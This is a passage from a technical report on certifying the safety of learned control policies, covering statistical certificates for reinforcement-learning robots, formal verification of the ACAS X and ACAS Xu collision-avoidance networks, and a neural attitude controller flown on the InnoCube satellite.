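For step 2, they use an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights in the direction that seems to help. Each random change $\zeta_i$ produces two policies, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. The algorithm runs both, gives them scores $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and after $n/2$ such pairs moves the weights along

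$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\big(h_i^+-h_i^-\big)\,\zeta_i.$$

If a policy had a single weight of 0.40 and the random change was 0.05, the algorithm would test weights of 0.45 and 0.35. It would raise the weight if they scored 120 and 100, respectively, and leave it unchanged if the scores were equal. A real network has many weights, and one pair of scores provides little information about any of them, so the method needs a very large number of simulated runs.

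A policy's score is its total reward minus a penalty for broken constraints. The algorithm adjusts the penalty during training, so engineers don't have to choose its size. To save time, it scores policies only on the stored scenarios where the current policy does worst. It first averages the results over these scenarios, then switches to the worst result after a failed test, because a good average can still include a fall.

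### What the certificate promises

The certificate states that, with confidence at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr\big(\text{the policy breaks a constraint or earns less than }\beta\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is the certified reward and the probability is over random scenarios. Curcio and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1%.

This limits the probability that a run includes any unsafe step, but still allows failures. Team B's drone, which crashed in 1% of scenarios, would satisfy the inequality. The certificate also covers only runs of a fixed length, which suits a drone flight better than a cooling plant that runs for years.

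The number of test runs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a policy's true failure rate is above $\varepsilon$. Its chance of getting through one random scenario is below $1-\varepsilon$, and its chance of getting through $N$ independent scenarios is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, the test needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

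Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give the same formula for control systems in general.

| Highest permitted failure rate, $\varepsilon$ | Confidence, $1-\delta$ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 1% | 99.9999% | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 99% | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of runs, but certifying one-tenth the failure rate takes ten times as many. If each simulated flight took one second, 4.6 million flights would take 53 days on one processor, or about 77 minutes on 1,000. Finding a policy that could complete them all without a failure would be harder. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million would have only a 1% chance of doing so.

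Because a single failure ends the test, even policies that meet the requirement often fail the test. A policy that fails in 0.5% of scenarios, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of completing 459 clean runs. Alamo and colleagues show how to tolerate a few failures in a longer test. By their formula, allowing up to five failures at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ requires 1,640 runs. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass that test about 99% of the time, compared with 63% for the 459-run test.

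### Why the tests ran longer than the minimum

Curcio and colleagues report that each certified policy had to pass well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, more than twice the minimum of 459, probably because of their stopping rule. A follow-up, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), uses sequential schemes of the kind that Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2019) developed in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*. These schemes estimate a probability, which is harder than checking that a policy never failed. According to Budde et al. (2025), a sound statistical model checker returns an interval at most $2\varepsilon$ wide that contains the true value with the stated confidence.

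A standard formula for estimating any probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ requires $N\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs, or about 26,500 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1%. A sequential scheme checks results as they arrive and can stop much sooner when failures are rare, but it would still tend to need more runs than a test designed only for policies with no failures.

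### Many tests, one certificate

The theorem that Curcio and colleagues take from Esposito and colleagues covers one test of one policy. SMC-ES may test many policies before one passes, and every test is another chance for an unsafe policy to slip through. With $K$ tests, the union bound adds up those chances:

$$\Pr(\text{some unsafe policy passes})\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{policy }k\text{ is unsafe and passes})\;\le\;K\delta.$$

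Ten tests at $\delta=1\%$ therefore guarantee only 90% confidence for the whole procedure. This bound is nearly tight if all ten policies have failure rates just above 1% and each test uses the minimum of 459 runs, because the chance that at least one policy passes is then almost 10%.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo restart each test from scratch and apply the guarantee only to the policy that finally passes. Restarting stops the policy from benefiting from scenarios it has trained on, but repeated testing still gives it extra chances to pass. In the thesis *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems*, Picchiami, who worked with Esposito, gives the confidence for the complete loop of optimisation and testing as $1-\delta$. This holds if each test is strict enough, which Alamo and colleagues ensure by making later tests longer.

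The extra runs in SMC-ES probably compensate for the repeated testing. A policy with a 1% failure rate has only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. By the union bound, the total chance of error would stay below 1% even after 230 such tests. The stated 99% confidence is therefore probably sound for these policies, although the theorem for a single test does not establish it by itself.

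### Most published policies fail the test

Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of policies that other researchers had trained. For these, they checked only safety, which required that the robot never enter a state defined as unhealthy for its task, such as having fallen over.

| Task | Policies tested | Policies that passed | Algorithms behind the passing policies |
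|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 | – |
| Ant | 7 | 1 | ARS |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 7 | 1 | TD3 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 | PPO, TD3, ARS, TQC |

Only six of the 25 policies passed. The other 19 may not have fallen often, because one fall is enough to fail the test. Their training also rewarded staying healthy but did not require it. The collection had ARS policies for three tasks, and two of them passed. ARS is a random-search method closely related to the optimiser in SMC-ES, but three policies are too few to show that random search produces safer ones.

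The follow-up reports failure rates for policies trained with standard algorithms and domain randomisation. Policies trained with SAC broke a constraint in 13.7% of scenarios on a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright, and in 8.6% on a quadrotor. Adding an adjustable penalty for violations reduced the rate to 2.6% on the cart-pole but raised it to 47.6% on the quadrotor. All the policies' learning curves had levelled off at similar average rewards, so the curves alone would not have shown these differences.

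### Certified rewards against published averages

SMC-ES produced certified policies for all four walking tasks. On the humanoid, the certified reward was 12,240, higher than the best average that Curcio and colleagues found in the literature.

| Task | Certified reward, SMC-ES | Best published average | Certified reward with noise, SMC-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 (DACER) | 10,978 |
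| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 (TD7) | 5,766 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 (TD7) | 4,722 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 (DACER) | 3,272 |

The first two columns of figures measure different things. A certified reward is a level that at least 99% of runs should reach, whereas the published figures are averages, typically over five to ten random seeds and taken from the best results in the last tenth of training. This makes the comparison unfavourable to SMC-ES. Its humanoid result is therefore impressive, because almost every run should beat the best competing policy's average. On the ant, the certified reward is 36% below the best average, but without an average for SMC-ES it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the stricter measure.

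The certificate for Curcio and colleagues' humanoid policy allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios and applies to the task's default starting states, which are small random variations on one standing pose. This is weaker than their claim that the policy never falls, whatever its initial state. In the trials without noise, only the starting state varied between scenarios. The certificate does not cover a humanoid that starts off leaning or is pushed halfway through.

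### Going fast without breaking the speed limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes six tasks that reward speed but forbid the robot to exceed a speed limit. Without that constraint, the policy with the highest reward would constantly exceed the limit. In the tasks where the robot could fall over, Curcio and colleagues also required it to stay upright.

They compared SMC-ES with eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, using the averages that Ji and colleagues published. For each task, the next table shows which of the eight had the fewest violations.

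| Task | Certified reward, SMC-ES | Certified reward with noise, SMC-ES | Fewest violations among the eight | Average reward of that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | 6,336 | 0 (CPPO-PID) | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | 2,988 | 3.63 (TRPO-Lag) | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | 3,002 | 3.72 (RCPO) | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 1,644 | 5.37 (CUP) | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | 2,811 | 0 (PPO-Lag) | 3,025 |
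| Swimmer | 158 | 94 | 17.31 (PCPO) | 60 |

The certified policies had no violations in their final tests on any of the six tasks. Their certified rewards were higher than the other algorithm's average on two tasks and between 2% and 8% lower on the other four. Avoiding violations therefore seems to have reduced reward only slightly.

The violation counts are harder to compare fairly. Of the 48 published results for the eight algorithms, 44 are at or below 25, a typical cost limit in this suite. If the algorithms were trained to that limit, most of them met it, and SMC-ES had a stricter target.

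Two of the 48 results show zero violations, but they are averages over ten evaluation rounds for each of several seeds. Ten runs of one policy without a violation would rule out only failure rates above about 37%, at 99% confidence. The policies behind these two results may be as safe as the certified ones, but this evidence can't establish it.

### Noise and computing time

Curcio and colleagues repeated every task with random sensor and motor errors to imitate some of the differences between a simulator and a real robot. At each step they multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor with a standard deviation of 1%, and added an error of about 1% of the permitted range to each motor command. SMC-ES again found a certified policy for every task. Most certified rewards fell, by 27% on Walker2d and by about 40% on the speed-limited swimmer, but two rose slightly, perhaps because training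 is partly random. Training with noise took more rounds of optimisation but fewer tests, probably because the noise had already exposed the policy to more varied situations.

These errors are milder than many real ones. They are independent from one step to the next, so they partly cancel out, whereas a faulty sensor may read too high for months, as a thermometer did at one of BCOOLER's plants. Multiplying a reading by a random factor also barely changes readings near zero, so a robot that measures its tilt from upright would get its most accurate readings when it is nearly balanced.

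The method takes much more computation than standard algorithms. For the humanoid, Curcio and colleagues estimate that it would need about 10,911 hours, or roughly 15 months, on a single processor core. They used up to 1,000 cores and finished in 16.6 hours. Published training times for the standard algorithms on the same task range from about 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Core hours and graphics-processor hours are not equivalent, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

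Adding processors brings diminishing returns. On HalfCheetah with a speed limit, going from 128 cores to 1,024 reduced the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02, about a fourfold gain from eight times the hardware, because the cores spent too much time sending network weights to one another. The follow-up avoids most of this traffic by having the cores share the seed of a random-number generator, so that each can reconstruct the same random changes.

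SMC-ES fits the second part of Curcio and colleagues' claim about the training method, since all the safety effort could go into the finished policy. But a certificate is evidence of safe deployment only if failures are about as common in the simulator as in reality, which SMC-ES cannot check.

### From a certificate to real hardware

Curcio and colleagues left tests on physical machines for later work. A month later, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested an extended method, Curr-ES, on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor.

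Curr-ES also determines the range of starting states in which the policy is safe. It begins with a small region around the target state, where a simple linear controller is provably safe for a simplified linear model of the machine. It trains and certifies a neural-network policy for that region, then stretches the region along one axis, such as tilt or speed, and tries to certify an updated policy for the larger region. If it can't, it goes back to the last certified policy and stops stretching the region along that axis. The process ends when the region can't be stretched along any axis.

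The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Most of this difference comes from the number of state variables, which is four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. If both figures are volume ratios, each axis grew by about 57% on average for both systems.

Curr-ES draws its test scenarios evenly from the whole region, so the certificate is weaker near the centre than it may appear. The quadrotor's region has twelve dimensions, and the inner part, scaled down by half in every direction, contains only about 0.02% of the volume. A policy could fail from every starting state in this inner part and still meet the 1% limit. This is unlikely in practice, since a drone that starts near the edge has to pass through the middle to reach its hover. But drones in service would often start near the centre, and the 1% limit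 does not apply to those starts taken separately.

On hardware, the team compared the linear controller with two final Curr-ES policies, one of them trained with noise in its sensors and motors. They ran each controller with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. On the cart-pole, the policy trained with noise settled within 1.7 seconds in all six test conditions. The one trained without noise took between 14 seconds and the full 20 seconds of the run. Both had passed the safety test in simulation with almost identical certified rewards of 445 and 448, so no one could have predicted this difference from their certificates.

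The quadrotor had to fly between waypoints in an indoor cage. Both neural-network policies completed the course even with the fan on, and the one trained with noise followed it more smoothly. The linear controller failed with the fan on. Its safety proof assumed a linear model with no disturbances, which the drone's real dynamics and the fan both violated. Every controller flown had some form of certificate, so the trials cannot show whether uncertified policies would have done worse.

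Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also compared the final policies with those from the first stage of training, which were certified for the smallest region but had passed the same statistical test with the same 1% limits. On the cart-pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise could not stabilise the pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed the course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real machine. The researchers conclude that a large certified region is essential for moving a policy to hardware and can serve as a measure of readiness. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training.

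## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a computed policy before flight

A certificate that allows failures in 1% of scenarios is far too weak for a system that keeps aircraft apart. Researchers working on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) therefore tried to prove how its policy behaves in every encounter of a given kind, including those too rare to turn up in random tests.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led development of ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the late-1970s system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems track a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advise the pilot how to avoid it. The airliner version of ACAS X gives vertical advisories such as "climb" or "do not descend", while the drone version, ACAS Xu, advises turns. Designers count any approach within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically as a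 collision.

### A policy computed without trial and error

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that the ACAS X design models an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the relative position and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. The transition probabilities give the chance that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A collision carries a very large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because needless advisories disrupt the pilot's work.

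Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of the encounter. The lowest expected cost from state $s$ is

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$.

As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory. When the intruder is close, the chance of a collision is 2% without an advisory and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 20 without an advisory and $1+1=2$ with one, so the policy advises a climb. One step earlier, the intruder has a 10% chance of coming close and otherwise passes safely. Waiting then has an expected penalty of $0.1\times2=0.2$, while advising a climb at once has a penalty of at least 1, so the policy waits.

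Unlike reinforcement learning, dynamic programming calculates the average value of the next states directly from the transition probabilities. It needs no training flights, even simulated ones, so there is no exploration and all the safety work concerns the finished policy.

To calculate the policy, the designers must supply a probability for every transition, which is practical only with a few state variables. The policy is also optimal only if aircraft behave as those probabilities describe.

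### From a large table to 45 small networks

The calculation produces a table of scores, one for each advisory in each state. During flight, the software looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and picks the advisory with the best score.

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 GB, and its developers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that approximate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no action needed), weak left, weak right, strong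 left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, which gives it about 13,300 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks together take up about 2.4 MB.

Compressing the table into a neural network made the policy harder to check. An engineer can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for infinitely many inputs between any two tested ones. Engineers had earlier tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because no number of simulations can rule out a faulty output on an untested input.

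### Which advisories are provably safe

Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region for each advisory in the table for airliners. This region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a collision.

Their model assumes exact sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship, the aircraft that carries ACAS X, changes only its vertical speed. Suppose the advisory is to climb and the pilot responds at once. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $r_v$ their closing speed and $h$ the intruder's height above the ownship at the start. Let $h_t$ be the least that the ownship will have climbed relative to the intruder by time $t$. The advisory is safe if, at every moment,

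$$|r-r_v t|>500\ \text{ft}\quad\text{or}\quad h<h_t-100\ \text{ft}.$$

The condition is that either the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally or the intruder is far enough below. Jeannin and colleagues derived similar conditions for the other advisories and for pilots who take a few seconds to respond.

They proved these regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. The theorem has the form $P\to[\alpha]Q$, which Platzer explains as follows: if $P$ holds at the start, $Q$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. Here $P$ means that the intruder is in a safe region, $\alpha$ lets ACAS X keep its advisory or switch to another safe one any number of times, and $Q$ means that the aircraft have not collided.

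The theorem does not cover the table, so Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe. With no delay, the share was 2.4%.

Not all of the remaining points were safe. In some, no advisory could guarantee safety, for instance because the aircraft were head-on and already too close. The published figures do not separate these states from the others.

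One counterexample shows how an advisory can cause a collision. The ownship is climbing at 50 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and 4,000 ft away, descending at 50 ft/s and closing at 180 ft/s, so one aircraft will be directly above the other after about 22 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing, the ownship will then be 1,111 ft above its starting height and the intruder 89 ft above that same height, so they will pass more than 1,000 ft apart. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 ft, and the intruder passes 66 ft below.

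Jeannin and colleagues traced this case largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. In other cases, the table gave no advisory until it was too late. For example, two aircraft closing at 2,350 ft/s had about seven seconds left before they met.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples would be less serious in flight, because ACAS X can correct an advisory a second later, whereas the comparison assumed the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. However, the comparison covered only the grid points, and interpolation between them can select an advisory that is not the best at any surrounding point. The comparison also ignored adjustments that the software makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground.

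*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extends the proofs to later changes of advisory. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game, so the proof can handle participants whose choices work against each other.

### Checking what the networks output

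Katz and colleagues checked the networks for drones with their tool, Reluplex. Given a range of inputs and a requirement on the output, Reluplex searches for an input in the range that violates the requirement. If the search shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds for the whole range.

The networks are hard to verify because their nodes, called ReLUs, pass positive numbers on unchanged but turn negative ones into zero. If someone knew which nodes were passing their input on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could complete the check. But 300 nodes with two modes each allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

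Reluplex temporarily allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input, leaving open whether the node is active or inactive. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits the problem into two cases, one for each mode, only when a node has needed five repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the modes of the rest were often already determined.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one, which made 171 checks.

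| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never ranks last | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: advise a turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
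| Six other properties, one network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The other violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

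### Correct outputs that end in a collision

Each of these checks examines one output at one moment, but a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves in response.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are flying head-on at 800 ft/s each, 16,000 ft apart, so they will meet in 10 seconds. The check requires a turn whenever an intruder is ahead and approaching. In this invented example, one set of networks always advises a strong right turn. In another set, the network used after a right turn advises left, and the one used after a left turn advises right.

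| Advisories over 10 seconds | Passes the check | Sideways movement by the time they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, … | Every second | About 2,000 ft |
| Right, left, right, left, … | Every second | About 210 ft |

In the second row, every left turn cancels the heading change from the right turn before it, so the aircraft weaves along almost its original line. It passes within 500 ft of the intruder, which counts as a collision. Yet each network, checked separately, meets the requirement for every input.

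A property can also apply too late to matter. The third property in the results for Reluplex covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, with both aircraft flying at 960 ft/s or more, so they are less than a second from impact. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 ft. All 42 networks satisfied the property, but the turn could not have prevented a collision in any of these encounters.

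A rule against alternating turns would catch the weaving aircraft, but engineers would have to think of every such fault in advance. Closed-loop verification avoids this by analysing the networks together with the aircraft's motion and checking directly whether a collision can happen.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis on the 45 networks. They made the conditions as favourable as possible by assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Sensor noise and slow pilots therefore cannot explain any unsafe behaviour found under these conditions.

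Their method starts from the collisions:

1. It divides all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5° of heading, which gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates which states one second earlier could have led there under the last advisory.
3. It rounds those states to a grid and runs the networks on them, keeping only the states in which the networks would really have given that advisory.
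4. It repeats the process, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If it gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path from the edge of the system's range to a collision.

The rounded policy may allow a path that the original policy does not, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks. They tried again with smaller cells if the aircraft missed each other in the replay.

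Bak and Tran usually found real collisions within a minute. In one, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. A second case is more worrying because the ownship was already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

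The method also proved the rounded policy safe over part of the operating range. For ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (roughly 590 to 710 knots), it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no possible collision. These speeds are faster than airliners cruise, and the proof does not cover the original networks, which had a collision at 964 ft/s, below the proven range.

Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions, nearly all between a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. A policy that fails this rarely would pass the 459-run test for a 1% failure rate more than 99% of the time. When the aircraft started at different heights, they collided only about once in every 21 million encounters.

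The usual measure of a collision avoidance system compares the number of simulated collisions with and without it. This can hide collisions that the system causes, because a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one still scores very well.

These failures occurred in an early prototype and are not direct evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding the inputs could make certification easier, since the network then has finitely many possible inputs, like the table it replaced, and still fits into a few megabytes.

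### How far exhaustive proofs reach

Tools that check a network's outputs have advanced quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition now includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The properties checked for that classifier concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The control problems are much smaller, and one, on the stability of a quadrotor's controller, has six inputs and 275 parameters. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, nine years after Reluplex.

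A computer proof may depend on how the computer rounds numbers. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee its answers. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could in principle get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly, but still give credit when the output is off by up to 0.0001.

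Closed-loop verification is much less advanced. The usual approach is reachability analysis, which starts with a set of states and, at each step, calculates a set containing every state the system could reach next, plus some it could not. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. However, the excess compounds. If each step made the set 5% too wide, it would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps, and the tool would report collisions that could never happen.

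Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error by tracking how the states at different steps depend on one another and by splitting the sets where they become too loose. They compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on a standard set of problems in discrete time. The following results are for five of the eight problems whose requirements can be met.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Fastest proof by any tool |
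|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 2.4 seconds |
| Steering a simple vehicle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking in two dimensions | 4 | 40 | None |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | None |

The largest system for which any tool completed a proof had six state variables. CLIPPER could calculate the reachable sets of a 12-variable aircraft for 20 steps, but that aircraft's controller does not meet its requirement. The failure on the four-variable docking problem shows that the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

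The time horizons are also short. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control problem that covers five seconds of driving and uses a controller with five layers of 20 nodes. The simple vehicle drives for ten seconds from a starting area only 0.05 units across in each direction. By contrast, one of Bak and Tran's collisions took 159 seconds to develop. Bak and Tran could cover the system's whole operating range because the aircraft's motion was simple and each network had only five inputs, but a walking robot's motion is more complex and its controller needs more inputs.

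The 2026 closed-loop competition used the same 12 problems as the year before, including a small vertical version of ACAS X with nine neural networks. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning also requires a correct and useful model of the learning environment, which is difficult to build but necessary for proving a policy safe.

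### Certifying a policy that might keep learning

The proofs for ACAS X were part of its development. The FAA paid for Jeannin and colleagues' work, and the design team used their counterexamples as stress tests. Aircraft developers need approval from certification authorities, and Collins Aerospace, which supplied one of the problems in Ladner and colleagues' competition, says that safety-critical aircraft functions require high-assurance design and verification methods to get it.

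Developers often present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) argue that safety cases are hard to write for learned controllers and that the traditional form can reinforce bias because it starts by asserting that the system is safe. They propose instead that developers answer 17 questions and give evidence for each answer. The questions include whether the training scenarios were varied enough and whether a person can take control during operation.

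Three developers tried it on their own drone and ground-vehicle projects. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, one described a specific statistical test. Another had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some onboard detection. The questions helped identify that gap, but someone still has to build the detector and show that it works.

Online learning creates a further problem for any safety case built on proofs about the policy, because each proof applies to only one set of weights. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to remove a fault, they have to check it again. Katz and colleagues' checks took about ten days of computing time, excluding those that timed out. A controller retrained every day, as BCOOLER was, would have been replaced about ten times before a single computer finished them.

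It is more practical to freeze the policy before flight, because the evidence that justified its approval would not apply if it changed its own weights between advisories. Developers could still collect flight data, train a new version on the ground and verify it before installing it. Faster verification methods make this easier, as Bak and Tran's 32-minute proof suggests.

Jeannin and colleagues propose using their safe regions as a safety filter in the manner of ModelPlex. A policy behind such a filter could keep learning without a new proof. However, the guarantee would no longer hold once the intruder turned, because the proof assumes straight flight.

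## A satellite controller trained on the ground and switched on in orbit

In October 2025, a neural network trained entirely in simulation turned a small satellite in orbit. It had neither a proof of the kind attempted for ACAS X nor a statistical certificate. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and the limits under which it flew.

The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and orbits about 520 km up. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built it to test a wireless data system and a battery that also serves as a wall. The learned controller, LeLaR, was added to the mission after engineers had finished designing the satellite. Nobody can reach InnoCube to repair it, so a controller that damaged it would have ended the other experiments too.

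### Turning a satellite with wheels

A satellite's attitude is its orientation in space. InnoCube controls its attitude with three reaction wheels, small motor-driven flywheels set at right angles to one another. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way, because their combined angular momentum stays the same:

$$I\,\Delta\omega=-J\,\Delta\Omega.$$

Here $I$ and $J$ are the moments of inertia of the satellite and the wheel, and $\Delta\omega$ and $\Delta\Omega$ are the changes in their speeds. Speeding up a wheel by 1,000 rpm turns InnoCube at about 8°/s around either of its short axes, but at about 35°/s around its long axis, where its moment of inertia is much smaller.

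The satellite already had a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes the torque from a fixed formula. For a turn around one axis, the formula is

$$\tau=-k_p\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}-k_d\Big(1+\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\Big)\,\omega,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle still to go and $\omega$ is the turning rate. The first term pushes the satellite towards the target and the second slows it down. With InnoCube's settings for a short axis, an error of 60° calls for a push of 2 millinewton-metres, the most a wheel can supply. If the satellite is already turning towards the target at about 6°/s, the two terms cancel.

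LeLaR replaces this formula with a neural network. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers and outputs a torque command for each wheel. The inputs include the remaining rotation, the turning rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, each for the current second and the one before. They also include the last wheel command, so the network has enough information to work out how the satellite is responding. The network has about 11,000 weights, slightly fewer than one ACAS Xu network, and takes 38 milliseconds to run on the satellite's 40 MHz processor.

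### Varying the simulated satellite

Training rewarded the network for moving closer to the target, with a larger reward for getting within about 1° of it. Djebko and colleagues used domain randomisation to prepare the network for a satellite that differed from the model.

| Quantity | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Satellite's moment of inertia | ±15% on each axis |
| Lowest and highest points of the orbit | ±5 km |
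| Starting turning rate | Up to 5°/s on each axis, in the final training |
| Error in cancelling the satellite's magnetism | ±10%, later ±25% |
| Sensor errors | Based on vacuum-chamber tests, enlarged by 20% |

The range for inertia was generous, since the final estimate differed from the design figures by at most 2.5%. The range for magnetism was only just wide enough. InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's field twisted it like a compass needle. The team had planned to counter this with two sets of onboard electromagnets, called magnetorquers, but for safety reasons it cancelled the software update that would have run both sets together. On the worst axis, one set could supply a magnetic moment of about 0.35 A·m² where 0.46 was needed. That left about 24% of the satellite's magnetism on that axis uncancelled, just inside the 25% range.

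### From the first network to the final one

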